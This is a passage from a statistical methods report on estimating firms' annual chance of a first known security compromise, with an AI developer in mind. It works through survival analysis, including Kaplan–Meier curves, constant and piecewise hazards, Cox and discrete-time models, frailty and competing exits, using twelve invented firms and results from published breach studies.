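A covariate can introduce the same mistake. Suppose a software company began training frontier models in 2020, but the analyst codes it as an AI developer from 2010. Ten years without a known compromise would then count in favor of AI developers, although the company was an ordinary software firm at the time. If it had been compromised in 2015, it might never have become an AI developer, or it might have left the risk set before it did. Alligon and colleagues describe a well-known study with this flaw, which found that actors who won Academy Awards lived almost four years longer than less successful actors. Winners had to live long enough to win, and a reanalysis found no significant difference.

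The usual correction for delayed entry, adjusting the risk set, works only if entry time is unrelated to later risk among firms with the same covariates. In a simulation in *Estimating survival parameters under conditionally independent left truncation* (2021), entry time and survival were related only through variables in the model. Cox's regression model was severely biased when it ignored delayed entry and unbiased when it adjusted the risk set. *Proximal Survival Analysis for Dependent Left Truncation* (2025) warns that this condition may fail in practice and develops a weighting method for such cases. The condition could fail, for example, if companies entered a study when they went public and tightened their security beforehand in ways the analyst could not see. A simple check is to add entry time to the model as a covariate and see whether late entrants have a different hazard from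 other firms at the same point on the time scale.

### Mergers, bankruptcies and subsidiaries

A firm's record should also end when it can no longer be observed as a separate firm. NAIC calculated its 3.1 percent rate as if all 7,602 insurers were present for all 11 years. Its regression sample has 49,694 firm-years from 7,219 insurers, an average of just under seven years each. If that average held for all 7,602, the rate would be closer to 5 percent.

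How to treat a bankruptcy or merger depends on which chance of compromise is being estimated. A company that no longer exists can't have its first compromise later, so closure is a competing risk, an event that rules out the one under study. Treating closure as censoring gives the chance of compromise if no firm ever closed. With an annual compromise hazard of 0.05 and an annual closure hazard of 0.03, that chance is 39 percent over ten years, but only 34 percent of firms would have a compromise before closing. The gap can be much wider. Alligon and colleagues cite transplant data in which the estimated five-year chance of relapse was 52 percent with death treated as censoring and 32 percent with death treated as a competing risk.

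An insurer that wants to know how many of today's firms will have a compromise within ten years needs the lower kind of figure. An AI developer planning for next year assumes it will still be operating, so it needs the hazard among firms that still exist. To estimate that hazard, the analyst can censor firms when they close, as long as closure is unrelated to the risk of compromise.

An acquired company leaves the risk set on the day the deal closes, and the buyer stays in it at its new size. If the analyst dates events by when the intrusion began, an intrusion that began at the acquired company before the purchase but became public afterwards belongs to the acquired company. Assigning it to the buyer would make companies that make many acquisitions look less secure than they were.

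Throughout the study, subsidiaries listed as separate firms will look safer than they are if the records assign their incidents to their parent companies. The Cyentia Institute suspects that this is partly why, in its data, the sector made up mainly of holding companies has unusually many incidents for its number of firms.

The count of firms at risk can also be too high. NAIC reported that insurers were roughly four times as likely to have an incident as depository institutions such as banks, using a count of 107,281 depository institutions. The United States has far fewer than that, so the count probably includes branches. If the real number was below about 27,000, depository institutions had a higher incident rate than insurers.

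The incidents, the firm list and the covariates all have to use the same unit, whether that is the parent company or the subsidiary. Google DeepMind, for example, is part of Alphabet. If the unit is the parent company, an intrusion into an unrelated Alphabet business would count as a compromise of a frontier AI developer, and the revenue covariate would be Alphabet's. A study of DeepMind alone would avoid this, but would need incident records detailed enough to show which part of Alphabet an intruder had reached.

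## Estimating a rate before adding firm characteristics

Once the analyst has the firms' entry and event dates, the simplest way to estimate a rate is to treat all firms as alike. This shows how much an analysis gains just from counting time correctly, and it provides a baseline rate that a model with firm characteristics has to outperform.

The twelve invented firms below are few enough to work through by hand. Half have high strategic value, meaning a capable attacker, especially a state, would gain a lot from what they hold. Each firm is observed for at most ten years from when its clock starts.

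| Firm | Strategic value | Years observed | First known compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 2 | Yes, at year 2 |
| B | High | 4 | Yes, at year 4 |
| C | High | 5 | No |
| D | High | 7 | Yes, at year 7 |
| E | High | 10 | No |
| F | High | 10 | No |
| G | Lower | 3 | No |
| H | Lower | 6 | Yes, at year 6 |
| I | Lower | 8 | No |
| J | Lower | 10 | No |
| K | Lower | 10 | No |
| L | Lower | 10 | No |

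Firms C, G and I left observation early, perhaps because larger companies bought them.

### The Kaplan–Meier curve

The Kaplan–Meier curve estimates the survival function without assuming anything about the shape of the hazard. It changes only when a firm has its first known compromise. At each such time, the analyst takes the share of the risk set that got through without a compromise and multiplies it by the previous value of the curve:

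S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all event times up to t,

where n is the number of firms in the risk set and d is the number that have the event at that time.

| Year | Firms in the risk set | Share getting through | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 11/12 | 0.917 |
| 4 | 10 | 9/10 | 0.825 |
| 6 | 8 | 7/8 | 0.722 |
| 7 | 7 | 6/7 | 0.619 |

The risk set falls from 12 to 10 between the first two rows because firm A has had its event and firm G has left. G's departure does not lower the curve, but it makes later drops larger because each remaining firm makes up a larger share of the risk set. The event at year 2 lowers the curve by 8 percentage points, and the event at year 7 lowers it by 10.

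The estimated chance of ten years without a known compromise is therefore 0.62. Counting firms gives 0.67, since eight of the twelve have no known compromise, but this assumes that C, G and I would all have reached year 10 without one. As *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve* points out, treating briefly observed patients as if they lived to the end of a study makes the survival estimate too high.

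The Kaplan–Meier curve instead assumes that each firm that left had the same chance of a later event as the firms that stayed. The curve was at 0.917 when G left at year 3 and at 0.619 at year 10, so G's chance of reaching year 10 without an event is 0.619/0.917, or 0.675. For C the chance is 0.75, and for I it is 1, because no firm had an event after year 7. Adding these three chances to the five firms that reached year 10 gives 7.425 firms out of 12, or 0.62 again.

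Dropping the three firms would err in the other direction, leaving five survivors out of nine, or 0.56. The error can be much larger. Kaplan and Meier, in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, describe a test that follows 100 items for two years and another 1,000 items for only the second of those years. In the first group, 30 items survive their first year and 15 of those survive their second. In the second group, 250 items survive their first year, when observation ends. Survival through an item's first year is therefore 280/1,100, or 0.255, and half of the items followed into a second year survive it, so two-year survival is about 0.127. Dropping the 250 items whose observation ended early would give 15/850, or 0.018.

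The curve for the twelve firms depends on the assumption that leaving is unrelated to later risk. If C, G and I had left because of compromises they never disclosed, the true share would be 5/12, or 0.42. Kaplan and Meier show that the recorded times and outcomes can't reveal such a problem, because a model in which events and departures are independent can always fit them. The analyst needs other information, such as why each firm left.

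Twelve firms also leave a wide margin of error. The usual formula for the variance is

S(t)² × sum of d/(n(n − d)) over all event times up to t.

At ten years this gives a standard error of 0.15 and a rough 95 percent interval of 0.32 to 0.92. Kaplan and Meier suggest converting the variance into an effective sample size, the number of fully observed firms that would give the same precision. Here it is about ten, so the early departures reduce precision as much as removing two firms from a fully observed sample would.

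*Piecewise Constant Hazard Estimation with the Fused Lasso* (2024) warns that the estimate becomes very unreliable at the end of the curve when firms are right-censored, and recommends stopping somewhat before the end of the observed period. The curve for the twelve firms is undefined beyond year 10, where the data only show that survival is between 0 and 0.62.

### Events divided by firm-years

A planner usually wants a single annual rate, and the easiest way to get one is to assume a constant hazard, h. Each firm's S(t) term in the likelihood is then exp(−ht), multiplied by h if the firm had an event. The twelve firms have four events and 85 firm-years between them, 38 from the high-value firms and 47 from the others. The full likelihood is

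h⁴ × exp(−85h).

The logarithm of the likelihood is 4 log h − 85h, which has a slope of 4/h − 85. The likelihood is highest where the slope is zero, so the estimated hazard is 4/85, or 4.7 percent a year. In general, the estimate is the number of events divided by the number of firm-years.

Rodríguez points out that we get exactly the same estimate and standard error if we treat the number of events as a Poisson count with a mean of h times the firm-years. The Poisson is the standard model for counts of rare events. With a constant hazard and no covariates, survival analysis is therefore just an ordinary pooled rate with the correct exposure.

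Exposure still has to be measured correctly, because counting ten years for every firm would give 4/120, or 3.3 percent. But the estimate depends only on the number of events and the total firm-years, so any group of firms with four events in 85 firm-years would get the same 4.7 percent. Three of the four events were at high-value firms. A hazard ratio could express that difference, but the constant-hazard model gives high-value firms and the others the same rate. An AI developer that switched from a properly calculated pooled rate to this model would learn nothing new about its own risk.

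The standard 95 percent interval for the rate is 1.3 to 12.0 percent a year. It comes from the chi-square distribution:

- The lower limit is the 2.5th percentile with 8 degrees of freedom, twice the number of events, divided by 2 × 85.
- The upper limit is the 97.5th percentile with 10 degrees of freedom, two more than before, divided by 2 × 85.

This interval is only approximate here, because a firm leaves the risk set after its first known compromise and nothing replaces it. Statisticians call the interval exact, but NIST's *Constant repair rate (HPP/exponential) model*, part of the US standards agency's handbook on product reliability, uses that term only for fixed-length tests in which each failed unit is repaired or replaced.

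The number of events largely determines how wide the interval is relative to the rate. With four events, the upper limit is about nine times the lower one. With 30 events, about as many as Whitman and colleagues had for the Fortune 1000, the limits calculated from NIST's factors are roughly 33 percent below and 43 percent above the estimate. Adding hundreds of firms with no known compromise would lower the estimated rate but wouldn't narrow the interval much relative to that rate.

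### From a rate to an annual probability

At a constant hazard, the chance of at least one event in w years is

1 − exp(−hw).

For the twelve firms, the annual chance of a first known compromise is 4.6 percent, with an interval of 1.3 to 11.4 percent. Over ten years the chance is 38 percent, while multiplying the rate by ten would give 47 percent. The constant-hazard model thus gives a ten-year survival of 0.62, which matches the Kaplan–Meier curve to two decimal places. This match is weak evidence of a constant hazard, because quite different hazards can produce the same ten-year survival.

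The formula also applies to groups of firms. Five firms observed for one year contribute as much exposure as one firm observed for five years, so the chance that at least one of them has its first known compromise within the year is 21 percent. This calculation assumes that the compromises are independent. If all five firms used the same vulnerable supplier, the chance of at least one compromise would be lower, but the chance of several at once would be higher.

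### Separate rates for separate periods

Rodríguez notes that events divided by exposure is the best estimate only if the hazard is constant. If the hazard changes, the result is an average that depends on when the firm-years fell. The simplest remedy is to divide time into periods and calculate a rate for each. A firm contributes to a period only the time it was at risk during that period, and its event counts only in the period when it happened. Firm D, for example, contributes five event-free years to the first half of the study, then two years and an event to the second half.

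| Years since the clock started | Firm-years | Events | Rate per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 54 | 2 | 3.7% | 0.4% to 13.4% |
| 5 to 10 | 31 | 2 | 6.5% | 0.8% to 23.3% |

Each half has two events, but the second has far fewer firm-years, so its rate is 1.7 times as high. The intervals for the two rates overlap almost completely, however, and if the hazard were constant, at least two of the four events would fall in the second half about 46 percent of the time. With 25 times as many firms and the same proportions, each half would have 50 events, and the 95 percent interval for the ratio would be about 1.2 to 2.6, which would be good evidence of a rising hazard.

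The choice of periods can also create an apparent trend. Dividing the same data at year 7 gives a rate of 5.8 percent a year before then and zero afterwards, which looks like a falling hazard. The analyst should therefore choose the periods before looking at the events. Rodríguez, in *The Piece-Wise Exponential Model*, recommends short periods where the hazard changes quickly and longer ones where it changes slowly. A few periods can be enough. In his example, four periods only roughly follow a smoothly falling hazard, but the resulting survival curve is indistinguishable from the true one.

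The same calculation in calendar time would show whether attacks are becoming more successful overall. The most recent period is the least reliable because many of its compromises may not be public yet. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis*, the time between attacks and reports by US businesses lengthened significantly after 2017. A growing delay could hide a real increase or make a steady rate appear to fall.

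Short periods often have no events. Janotti, Pedroso de Lima and Henriques-Rodrigues (2026), in *Intensity-Based Estimation of Extreme Value Models for Highly Censored Data*, estimate each period's standard error as the square root of the number of events divided by the exposure. With no events, the estimated hazard is zero and their method gives no usable standard error, so they leave such periods out of the next stage of their model. An analyst calculating an overall rate should keep these periods. Leaving out the 16 event-free firm-years after year 7 would raise the twelve firms' rate from 4.7 to 5.8 percent.

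### What zero events can rule out

A record with no events can't show that the hazard is zero, but it can limit how high the hazard is likely to be. The chance of no events in T firm-years is exp(−hT). Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for h gives

h = −log(0.05)/T, or about 3/T.

If the true hazard were any higher, the chance of seeing at least one event would have been more than 95 percent. For the 16 firm-years after year 7, the bound is 19 percent a year. The absence of events in those years is thus entirely compatible with the 5.8 percent rate before them. (Strictly, an analyst who picks out those years because they have no events can no longer claim 95 percent confidence.)

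Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives 3/n as the maximum risk of a complication that has not yet occurred in n patients, when n is greater than 30. With fewer observations, 3/n is noticeably too high as a bound on the probability. For example, ten firm-years without an event give a bound of 0.30 on the annual hazard but 26 percent on the annual probability.

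The bound is also one-sided. A two-sided 95 percent interval, like the one for the four events, would have an upper limit of about 3.7/T.

If the hazard varies between firms, 3/T still bounds the average over the observed firm-years, but a single firm could be at much higher risk. The bound also requires the firms' outcomes to be independent, and it covers only compromises that would have become known. If half of all compromises stay secret, the bound on the hazard of any compromise, known or not, doubles to 6/T.

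Using the bound as a cautious estimate can greatly overstate the risk when someone combines several bounds. Suppose five groups of firms each have 20 firm-years and no events. The bound for each group is 15 percent a year, so the average of the five bounds is also 15 percent. The bound for all 100 firm-years together is only 3 percent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's overestimation compounds in this way when people combine probabilities. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) likewise argues that upper bounds meant to be conservative can backfire in later decisions. It recommends starting from a prior, a stated range of plausible rates based on other evidence.

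A convenient prior can be written as if it were earlier data, with a events in b firm-years. After r new events in T new firm-years, the average estimate is (a + r)/(b + T). Suppose the prior is the twelve firms' first seven years, which had four events in 69 firm-years. Adding the 16 event-free years gives 4/85, or 4.7 percent, which is exactly the pooled rate. Giving the earlier years half as much weight, as two events in 34.5 firm-years, lowers the estimate to 4.0 percent. Pooling therefore treats the earlier record as fully relevant to the later one.

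## Fitting hazard models with firm characteristics

Unlike the constant-hazard model, a regression model can give the high-value firms among the twelve invented ones a different rate from the others. Cox (1972), in *Regression Models and Life-Tables*, proposed the one that most analysts still use:

h(t|x) = h₀(t) × exp(βx).

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, x is a covariate and β is its coefficient. If x is 1 for high-value firms and 0 for the others, h₀(t) is the hazard of a lower-value firm and exp(β) is the hazard ratio. The model multiplies the hazard ratios of several covariates. If being in finance doubles the hazard and high strategic value triples it, the model gives a high-value finance firm six times the baseline hazard, even if the data include no such firm.

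### Why this firm and not another?

Cox found a way to estimate β without knowing the baseline hazard. At each event, the analyst calculates the probability that this firm had its first known compromise, given that one firm in the risk set did. That probability is the firm's exp(βx) divided by the sum of exp(βx) over the whole risk set. The baseline hazard cancels because it is the same for every firm at that moment.

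In the invented data, each high-value firm has a weight of r, the hazard ratio, and each lower-value firm has a weight of 1.

| Year | Compromised firm | High-value firms at risk | Lower-value firms at risk | Probability that it was this firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A (high) | 6 | 6 | r/(6r + 6) |
| 4 | B (high) | 5 | 5 | r/(5r + 5) |
| 6 | H (lower) | 3 | 5 | 1/(3r + 5) |
| 7 | D (high) | 3 | 4 | r/(3r + 4) |

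Multiplying the entries in the last column gives the partial likelihood, which is highest when r is about 3.7. At that value, the chance that the compromised firm is high-value is 79 percent at each of the first two events, 69 percent at the third and 74 percent at the fourth. These probabilities add up to three, the number of high-value firms that had an event. If strategic value made no difference, the expected number would be 1.8.

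The 95 percent interval for the hazard ratio runs from about 0.4 to 36, so the data are compatible with high-value firms having anywhere from less than half the hazard of the others to about 36 times as much. Cox's test for a difference between two groups gives a p-value of 0.23, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

The partial likelihood uses only the order of the events, not the time between them. Cox reasoned that the baseline hazard could be zero between events, so those intervals carry no information about β. Cox also expected leaving the baseline hazard unspecified to lose little information in most cases. It loses almost none here, since high-value firms had three events in 38 firm-years and the others had one in 47, and the ratio of those rates is also 3.7.

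### From a ratio to a rate

A hazard ratio compares the hazards of two groups of firms but doesn't give the hazard of either. A ratio of 3.7 between high-value and lower-value firms could mean hazards of 0.37 and 0.1 percent a year, or 37 and 10 percent. An AI developer that knows only the ratio can't tell which of these to plan for.

The same problem affects decisions about defenses. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, describe a hypothetical trial in which endocrine therapy for breast cancer halves the hazard in two groups of patients, with annual risks of 2.5 and 7.5 percent without treatment. Five-year survival rises by 5.8 percentage points in the first group and 14.9 in the second. Likewise, a security measure with a hazard ratio of 0.5 would prevent far more compromises at firms that attackers often breach than at firms they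 rarely breach.

To get a rate, the analyst has to estimate the baseline in a second step, usually with a method by the statistician Norman Breslow. Each event adds 1 divided by the total weight of the risk set to the cumulative baseline hazard. For the invented firms, with r at 3.7, the four additions are 1/28.2, 1/23.5, 1/16.1 and 1/15.1, which makes H₀(10) about 0.206. The chance of no known compromise by time t is then

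S(t|x) = exp(−H₀(t) × exp(βx)).

A lower-value firm has a 19 percent chance of a first known compromise within ten years, and a high-value firm has a 53 percent chance. The high-value firm's chance is 2.9 times as high, not 3.7 times, because as the years pass, many high-value firms have already had their first known compromise and are no longer at risk of one.

Averaged over the ten years, the hazards are 2.1 and 7.6 percent a year. But Breslow's estimate of the cumulative baseline hazard increases only at the observed events, so taken literally it implies that a firm that has reached year 8 without a compromise has no chance of one in the next two years. To forecast next year's rate, the analyst has to smooth the baseline hazard or assume a shape for it.

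### Giving the baseline a shape

Cox called this "in many ways the most natural approach", although the 1972 paper did not pursue it. The simplest shape is a constant. Three others are common:

- **Weibull:** h₀(t) = λkt^(k−1). The hazard rises over time if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1.
- **Gompertz:** h₀(t) = λexp(γt). The hazard changes by the same percentage every year.
- **Piecewise constant:** the hazard has a separate level in each of several periods.

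According to *Survival prediction models* (Suresh, Severn and Ghosh, 2022), these models are more precise than Cox's if the chosen shape is right, but the wrong shape can bias the results.

The choice of hazard shape often makes little difference to a forecast of next year's hazard. Suppose the hazard is 5 percent a year at year 5 and 7 percent at year 10. A Weibull curve through those two points gives 7.3 percent at year 11, a Gompertz curve gives 7.5 percent, and a piecewise model that carries the last level forward gives 7 percent. By year 20, the figures are 9.8, 13.7 and 7 percent. A long forecast therefore depends mostly on an assumed shape that has not been tested against data.

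The choice between a Gompertz and a Weibull hazard can depend partly on how time is measured. Moving the start of the clock changes only λ in a Gompertz model, so the model works well in calendar time, where year zero is arbitrary. A Weibull hazard starts at zero if k is above 1 and at infinity if k is below 1, so it makes sense only if the analyst trusts the starting date. That is difficult when the clock measures time since a firm became a worthwhile target. A piecewise model is the best of the three when the hazard may have jumped, for example after a new disclosure law, but the estimated hazard for the latest period may come from very few events.

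Some distributions are poor choices for any waiting time. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* used a normal distribution for the time to a firm's next breach. For firms with no breach, it set the standard deviation equal to the assumed average wait, which puts about 16 percent of the probability on waits of less than zero days.

### One row per firm per year

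Revenue, staff numbers and security budgets usually come as yearly figures, and the analyst may know only the year of a compromise. A discrete-time model suits such data. Each firm gets one row for every year it is at risk, with a 1 if it had its first known compromise that year and a 0 otherwise. The twelve invented firms produce 85 rows, four of them with a 1. The remaining steps are to define variables for the baseline and run an ordinary regression for yes-or-no outcomes, which course materials from the University of Essex describe as very easy.

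The 85 rows from twelve firms can be treated as separate observations. Suresh and colleagues explain that the method does not assume that a firm's years are independent. The probability of a firm's whole record is the product of its yearly probabilities, each conditional on no event before that year, and this product has the same form as the likelihood for independent rows.

The regression needs a formula that connects the yearly probability, p, to the covariates. The best choice for firms is usually the complementary log-log link:

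log(−log(1 − p)) = a + βx,

where a can differ from year to year. This follows from the continuous model. If the baseline hazard adds up to H over a year, a firm's chance of an event that year is 1 − exp(−H × exp(βx)), and rearranging gives the formula with a = log H. The coefficient therefore has the same meaning as in Cox's model, and exp(β) is still a hazard ratio. The more familiar logistic regression would give an odds ratio. *Analyzing Response Times and Other Types of Time-to-Event Data* prefers the log-log version when an event can happen at any point within an interval, as a compromise can.

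An equivalent formula, which appears in *Assessing robustness of hazard ratio estimates to outcome misclassification*, is convenient for planning. If p₀ is the yearly chance for a reference firm, a firm with hazard ratio r has a chance of

1 − (1 − p₀)^r.

If r is 3.7, a reference chance of 2.1 percent becomes 7.6 percent, and one of 30 percent becomes 73 percent. Multiplying 30 percent by 3.7 would give 111 percent, which is impossible.

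Yearly data also cause trouble for Cox's model because several firms may have their event in the same year. The partial likelihood depends on the order of events, so software has to use an approximation. The discrete-time model doesn't need this approximation, but it does need a rule for firms that leave partway through a year. Suresh and colleagues warn that counting the whole year for these firms can bias the hazard downward. One alternative they describe is to count the year only if the firm was present for at least half of it.

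A small study should seldom fit a separate baseline level for every year, because any year without an event gets an estimated hazard of zero. Using bands of several years avoids this. If the baseline follows calendar time, the analyst must still decide whether next year's hazard will resemble the last band's or continue a trend, and should publish that choice with the forecast.

### Characteristics that change

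During a long study, a firm may double in size, triple its security budget or begin training frontier models. Cox's model allows for such changes by comparing the values that all firms in the risk set have at the time of each event. As Poirot-Bourdain and colleagues describe, each row of the data covers an interval in which a firm's covariates stay the same.

Each firm characteristic has to be measured before the compromise. Suppose every firm spends $10 million a year on security and raises this to $15 million in the year it is compromised. Every firm-year at risk with the higher budget would then include a compromise, and none with the lower budget would. A regression on same-year spending would give the higher budget an infinite hazard ratio, even though the extra spending was a response to the compromise.

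Firms may raise their security budgets after discovering an intruder, which can make higher budgets appear to increase the risk of compromise. Using the previous year's budget avoids this problem if the analyst knows when the intrusion began. If the analyst knows only the date of public disclosure, the problem can remain, because the firm may have discovered the intruder and raised its budget more than a year before that date. A longer lag would help, but the budget information would be older.

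*Impact of family practice continuity of care on unplanned hospital use* is a useful template for the design. It relates the hospital use of patients with serious mental illness in each three-month period to how consistently they saw the same family practice over the previous 12 months. It also uses the complementary log-log link and a separate baseline level for each period.

Lagged covariates also make forecasting easier. If a model predicts next year's hazard from this year's characteristics, an AI developer can enter its current figures to estimate its chance of compromise next year. With a model that uses same-year characteristics, the developer would first have to forecast its size and budget.

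One year's budget may still be a poor measure of defenses that a firm built over a decade. Poirot-Bourdain and colleagues describe a model that replaces the current value with a weighted sum of past values and estimates the weights from the data. This model could show how long security spending takes to have an effect, but it has several more coefficients to estimate. With a few dozen events, it is probably safer to average spending over a period chosen in advance, such as three years.

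### Differences nobody measured

Two firms of the same size, sector and budget can differ greatly in how easy they are to break into. Statisticians call such unmeasured differences frailty. These differences can make a group's hazard fall even when no firm in it becomes safer.

*Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) gives an example. Half of a population has a constant hazard of 0.5 a year and the other half has 0.1, because of an undiscovered risk factor. The population's hazard starts at 0.3. After five years, about 12 percent of those without an event belong to the high-risk half, and the population's hazard has fallen to about 0.15. It continues to fall toward 0.1 as the remaining high-risk members have their events.

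The lower rate would be a reasonable forecast for a firm picked at random from those with no known compromise after five years, but it would be far too low for a new firm, which has not been through the same selection. An analyst who overlooked this selection might conclude from the pattern that companies get better at defending themselves with age.

A common way to model frailty is to give each firm a fixed multiplier on its hazard. If h(t) is the hazard of a firm whose multiplier is 1, and the multipliers follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 1 and a variance of v, the hazard of the remaining group is

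h(t) / (1 + v × H(t)).

With a constant h of 0.05 and a variance of 1, the group's hazard falls to 0.033 after ten years.

Frailty also distorts comparisons between groups, because the group with the higher hazard loses its vulnerable members sooner. Suppose high strategic value multiplies every firm's hazard by 3.7, lower-value firms start with a hazard of 0.02 a year, and v is again 1. Among the firms not yet compromised after ten years, the hazard ratio is only about 2.6. *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data* points out that a real decline in the effect could also lower the ratio. The two explanations are hard to distinguish using only data on first compromises. Data on repeated compromises at the same firms would help more, since a firm with high frailty should keep being compromised.

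Better covariates reduce the problem by capturing more of the differences between firms. Bartlett and colleagues also note that the distortion is smaller when events are rare or the unmeasured differences are modest. The distortion is therefore likely to matter less in a study of intrusions into internal systems than in one that counts every phishing email.

### Firms that leave for other reasons

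The analyst can handle acquisitions and other competing exits in two ways, and they can give opposite impressions of the same covariate.

The first approach is to censor each firm when it leaves and fit a hazard model as usual. This estimates the cause-specific hazard, which is the rate of compromise among firms that are still independent. The second is the Fine–Gray model, which relates covariates to the share of all firms that have a compromise before any other exit. *Analysis and design of randomised clinical trials involving competing risks endpoints* explains that this model, unusually, keeps anyone who has a competing event in the risk set forever, as if the time to the main event were infinite.

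Suppose two groups of start-ups have the same compromise hazard of 0.05 a year. Larger companies acquire firms in the first group at a rate of 0.02 a year and firms in the second, which have more desirable technology, at 0.15. Within ten years, 36 percent of the first group are compromised while independent, but only 22 percent of the second. A Fine–Gray model would estimate a hazard ratio well below 1 for desirable technology, as if it protected firms from attackers. The cause-specific hazard ratio would correctly be 1.

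Statistical Horizons, a statistics training company, argues that the Fine–Gray model is not valid for questions about causes and recommends cause-specific hazards instead. An AI developer also needs these hazards to plan for next year. *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* (2016) recommends the cumulative incidence function for estimating the share of firms that are compromised before being acquired. For each short period, the analyst multiplies the chance that a firm has so far been neither compromised nor acquired by the chance that such a firm is compromised in that period, then adds the products across periods.

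Acquisitions can still bias the estimated cause-specific hazard. If buyers avoid firms with obviously weak security, the firms that stay independent will be more vulnerable than those that were acquired, and the estimate will be too high for firms in general.

### When the hazard ratio changes over time

Cox's model assumes proportional hazards, meaning that if high-value firms have 3.7 times the hazard of other firms at year 1, they also have 3.7 times the hazard at year 9. Frailty alone is enough to break this assumption, so Bartlett and colleagues consider it unlikely to hold exactly in practice. In their example, a treatment halves each person's hazard, but the hazard ratio between the treated and untreated groups rises from 0.5 to about 0.7 at year 5 and eventually returns to 0.5. The analyst therefore needs to check whether the ratio changes enough to affect the forecast.

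The usual check uses Schoenfeld residuals. At each event, the residual is the compromised firm's covariate minus the average in the risk set, with each firm weighted by its hazard ratio. For the four invented events, the residuals are +0.21, +0.21, −0.69 and +0.26. They always sum to zero at the estimated β. If the hazard ratio is constant, they should also show no trend over time. A downward trend would mean that the hazard ratio is falling.

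*Green production as a factor of survival for innovative startups* (2020), which models how soon Italian start-ups leave the market, names the Grambsch–Therneau test as a formal version of this check. Cox suggested adding the covariate multiplied by time to the model and testing whether that term's coefficient differs from zero. Either test can easily miss a large change in the hazard ratio when there are few events, so a non-significant result in a small study is weak evidence that the hazards are proportional.

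If the hazard ratio changes over time, the analyst can estimate a separate ratio for each period or let it vary smoothly. Separate estimates each rely on fewer events, which can make them unstable. When the invented data are split at year 5, the estimated ratio is infinite in the first half, because no lower-value firm had an event, and about 1.5 in the second. If the covariate is included only as an adjustment, it may be better to give each of its categories a separate baseline hazard. A model with a separate baseline for each sector, for example, doesn't estimate a hazard ratio for sector, but it can still estimate one for security spending within sectors.

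A more flexible model is not always better. In the website study *Attributing Hacks*, a model whose hazard could move freely up and down severely overfitted the data, fitting chance patterns that did not recur in other data. A version whose hazard could only rise or stay level was slightly too rigid but still performed significantly better than Cox's model.

Reporting a single hazard ratio despite the change is riskiest when someone else will apply it to different firms. *Comparative effectiveness research with average hazard for censored time-to-event outcomes* explains that Cox's estimate then depends on the study's pattern of censoring. If the true ratio is 6 for the first three years and 1 afterwards, a study that follows firms for three years will report about 6, while a longer one will report something lower. Neither figure would be reliable for an AI developer in its eighth year as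 a target. Probabilities of compromise for each kind of firm over stated periods are easier to interpret, which is why Dumas and Stensrud prefer them to hazard ratios.

### Choosing a model

The discrete-time model is usually the best starting point for estimating an AI developer's annual chance of a first known compromise, because it uses yearly firm data and produces an annual probability directly. Cox's model is a useful check on the hazard ratios because it does not require assuming a shape for the baseline hazard.

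| Model | When to use it | Main weakness for forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Cox | Event dates are precise and the aim is to compare firms | Needs a second step to give a rate, and the resulting baseline is jumpy |
| Discrete-time, complementary log-log | Covariates or event dates are yearly | Years with few events need grouping |
| Piecewise constant | Dates are precise and the hazard may jump between periods | The latest level may come from very few events |
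| Gompertz | The hazard changes by a steady percentage, especially in calendar time | Errors in the trend compound over long forecasts |
| Weibull | The hazard rises or falls smoothly from a reliable starting date | Results depend heavily on that date |

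## Measuring size, sector, security spending and strategic value, and what studies have found

To compare firms by a characteristic, the models in the previous section need its value for every firm, dated before any compromise. Company accounts and industry codes usually provide this for size and sector. Strategic value and security spending probably matter more for a frontier AI developer, but outsiders can rarely observe either directly.

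### Size

Revenue, headcount and market value are the usual measures of firm size. A larger firm has more staff and computers to attack, attracts more attention and usually has more to steal, but it can also afford better security. The estimated effect of size is the net effect of these differences.

Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, studied listed US companies from 2005 to 2014. They counted only hacking and malware attacks in which outsiders took personal information, and found 188 at 144 companies. After merging attacks on the same company in the same year, they had 153 company-years with an attack and 47,310 without one, a rate of 0.32 percent a year. They then used a probit regression to predict the probability of an attack each year from that year's company characteristics. This is similar to a discrete-time hazard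 model, but the coefficients are not hazard ratios. Larger companies were more likely to be successfully attacked. So were Fortune 500 members, even after allowing for size, which suggests that visibility also matters.

Part of this size effect may come from how Kamiya and colleagues counted attacks. They assigned attacks on unlisted subsidiaries to the listed parent, and these made up 82 of the 188 attacks. A company with fifty subsidiaries therefore had many more ways to enter the data than a company with none. The regression also kept companies in the sample after their first attack, so it estimates the chance of any attack in a given year rather than a first attack.

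Revenue and headcount can give different results as measures of firm size. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues analyzed 993 firms from an Israeli government survey of 2020–2021. In one of their regressions, firms with revenue above 400 million shekels were 14 percentage points more likely to have handled an attack in the past 12 months. Having at least 250 employees added 5 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. An AI developer can have few employees for its revenue, so the choice of measure could change its predicted rate considerably. However, the survey's definition of an attack is much broader than an intrusion because it includes failed attempts that a security team dealt with, and 46 percent of the firms reported at least one attack.

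The effect of size may also change direction as firms grow. *Cyberattacks and Firm Size*, a 2025 analysis by the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, plots scores from CyberCube, whose security ratings insurers use to set prices. Exposure to attack rises with revenue in every sector. Security scores are fairly high for very small firms, lower for firms with revenue between $1 million and $10 million, and much higher for the largest. The paper's explanation is that firms in the middle are rich enough to attract attackers but can't afford strong defenses. An AI start-up could already have valuable models while its revenue is in that middle range.

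These scores come from a model, not from observed breaches, so some of the pattern could reflect CyberCube's assumptions if it uses size as an input. The Cyentia Institute's 2022 figures for all US firms give independent reason to let the effect of size vary with revenue. In those figures, a tenfold increase in revenue raises the annual chance of an incident almost fivefold at the bottom of the revenue range but only about twofold at the top. A single coefficient for the logarithm of revenue would average over this difference, so the analyst should at least test a squared term.

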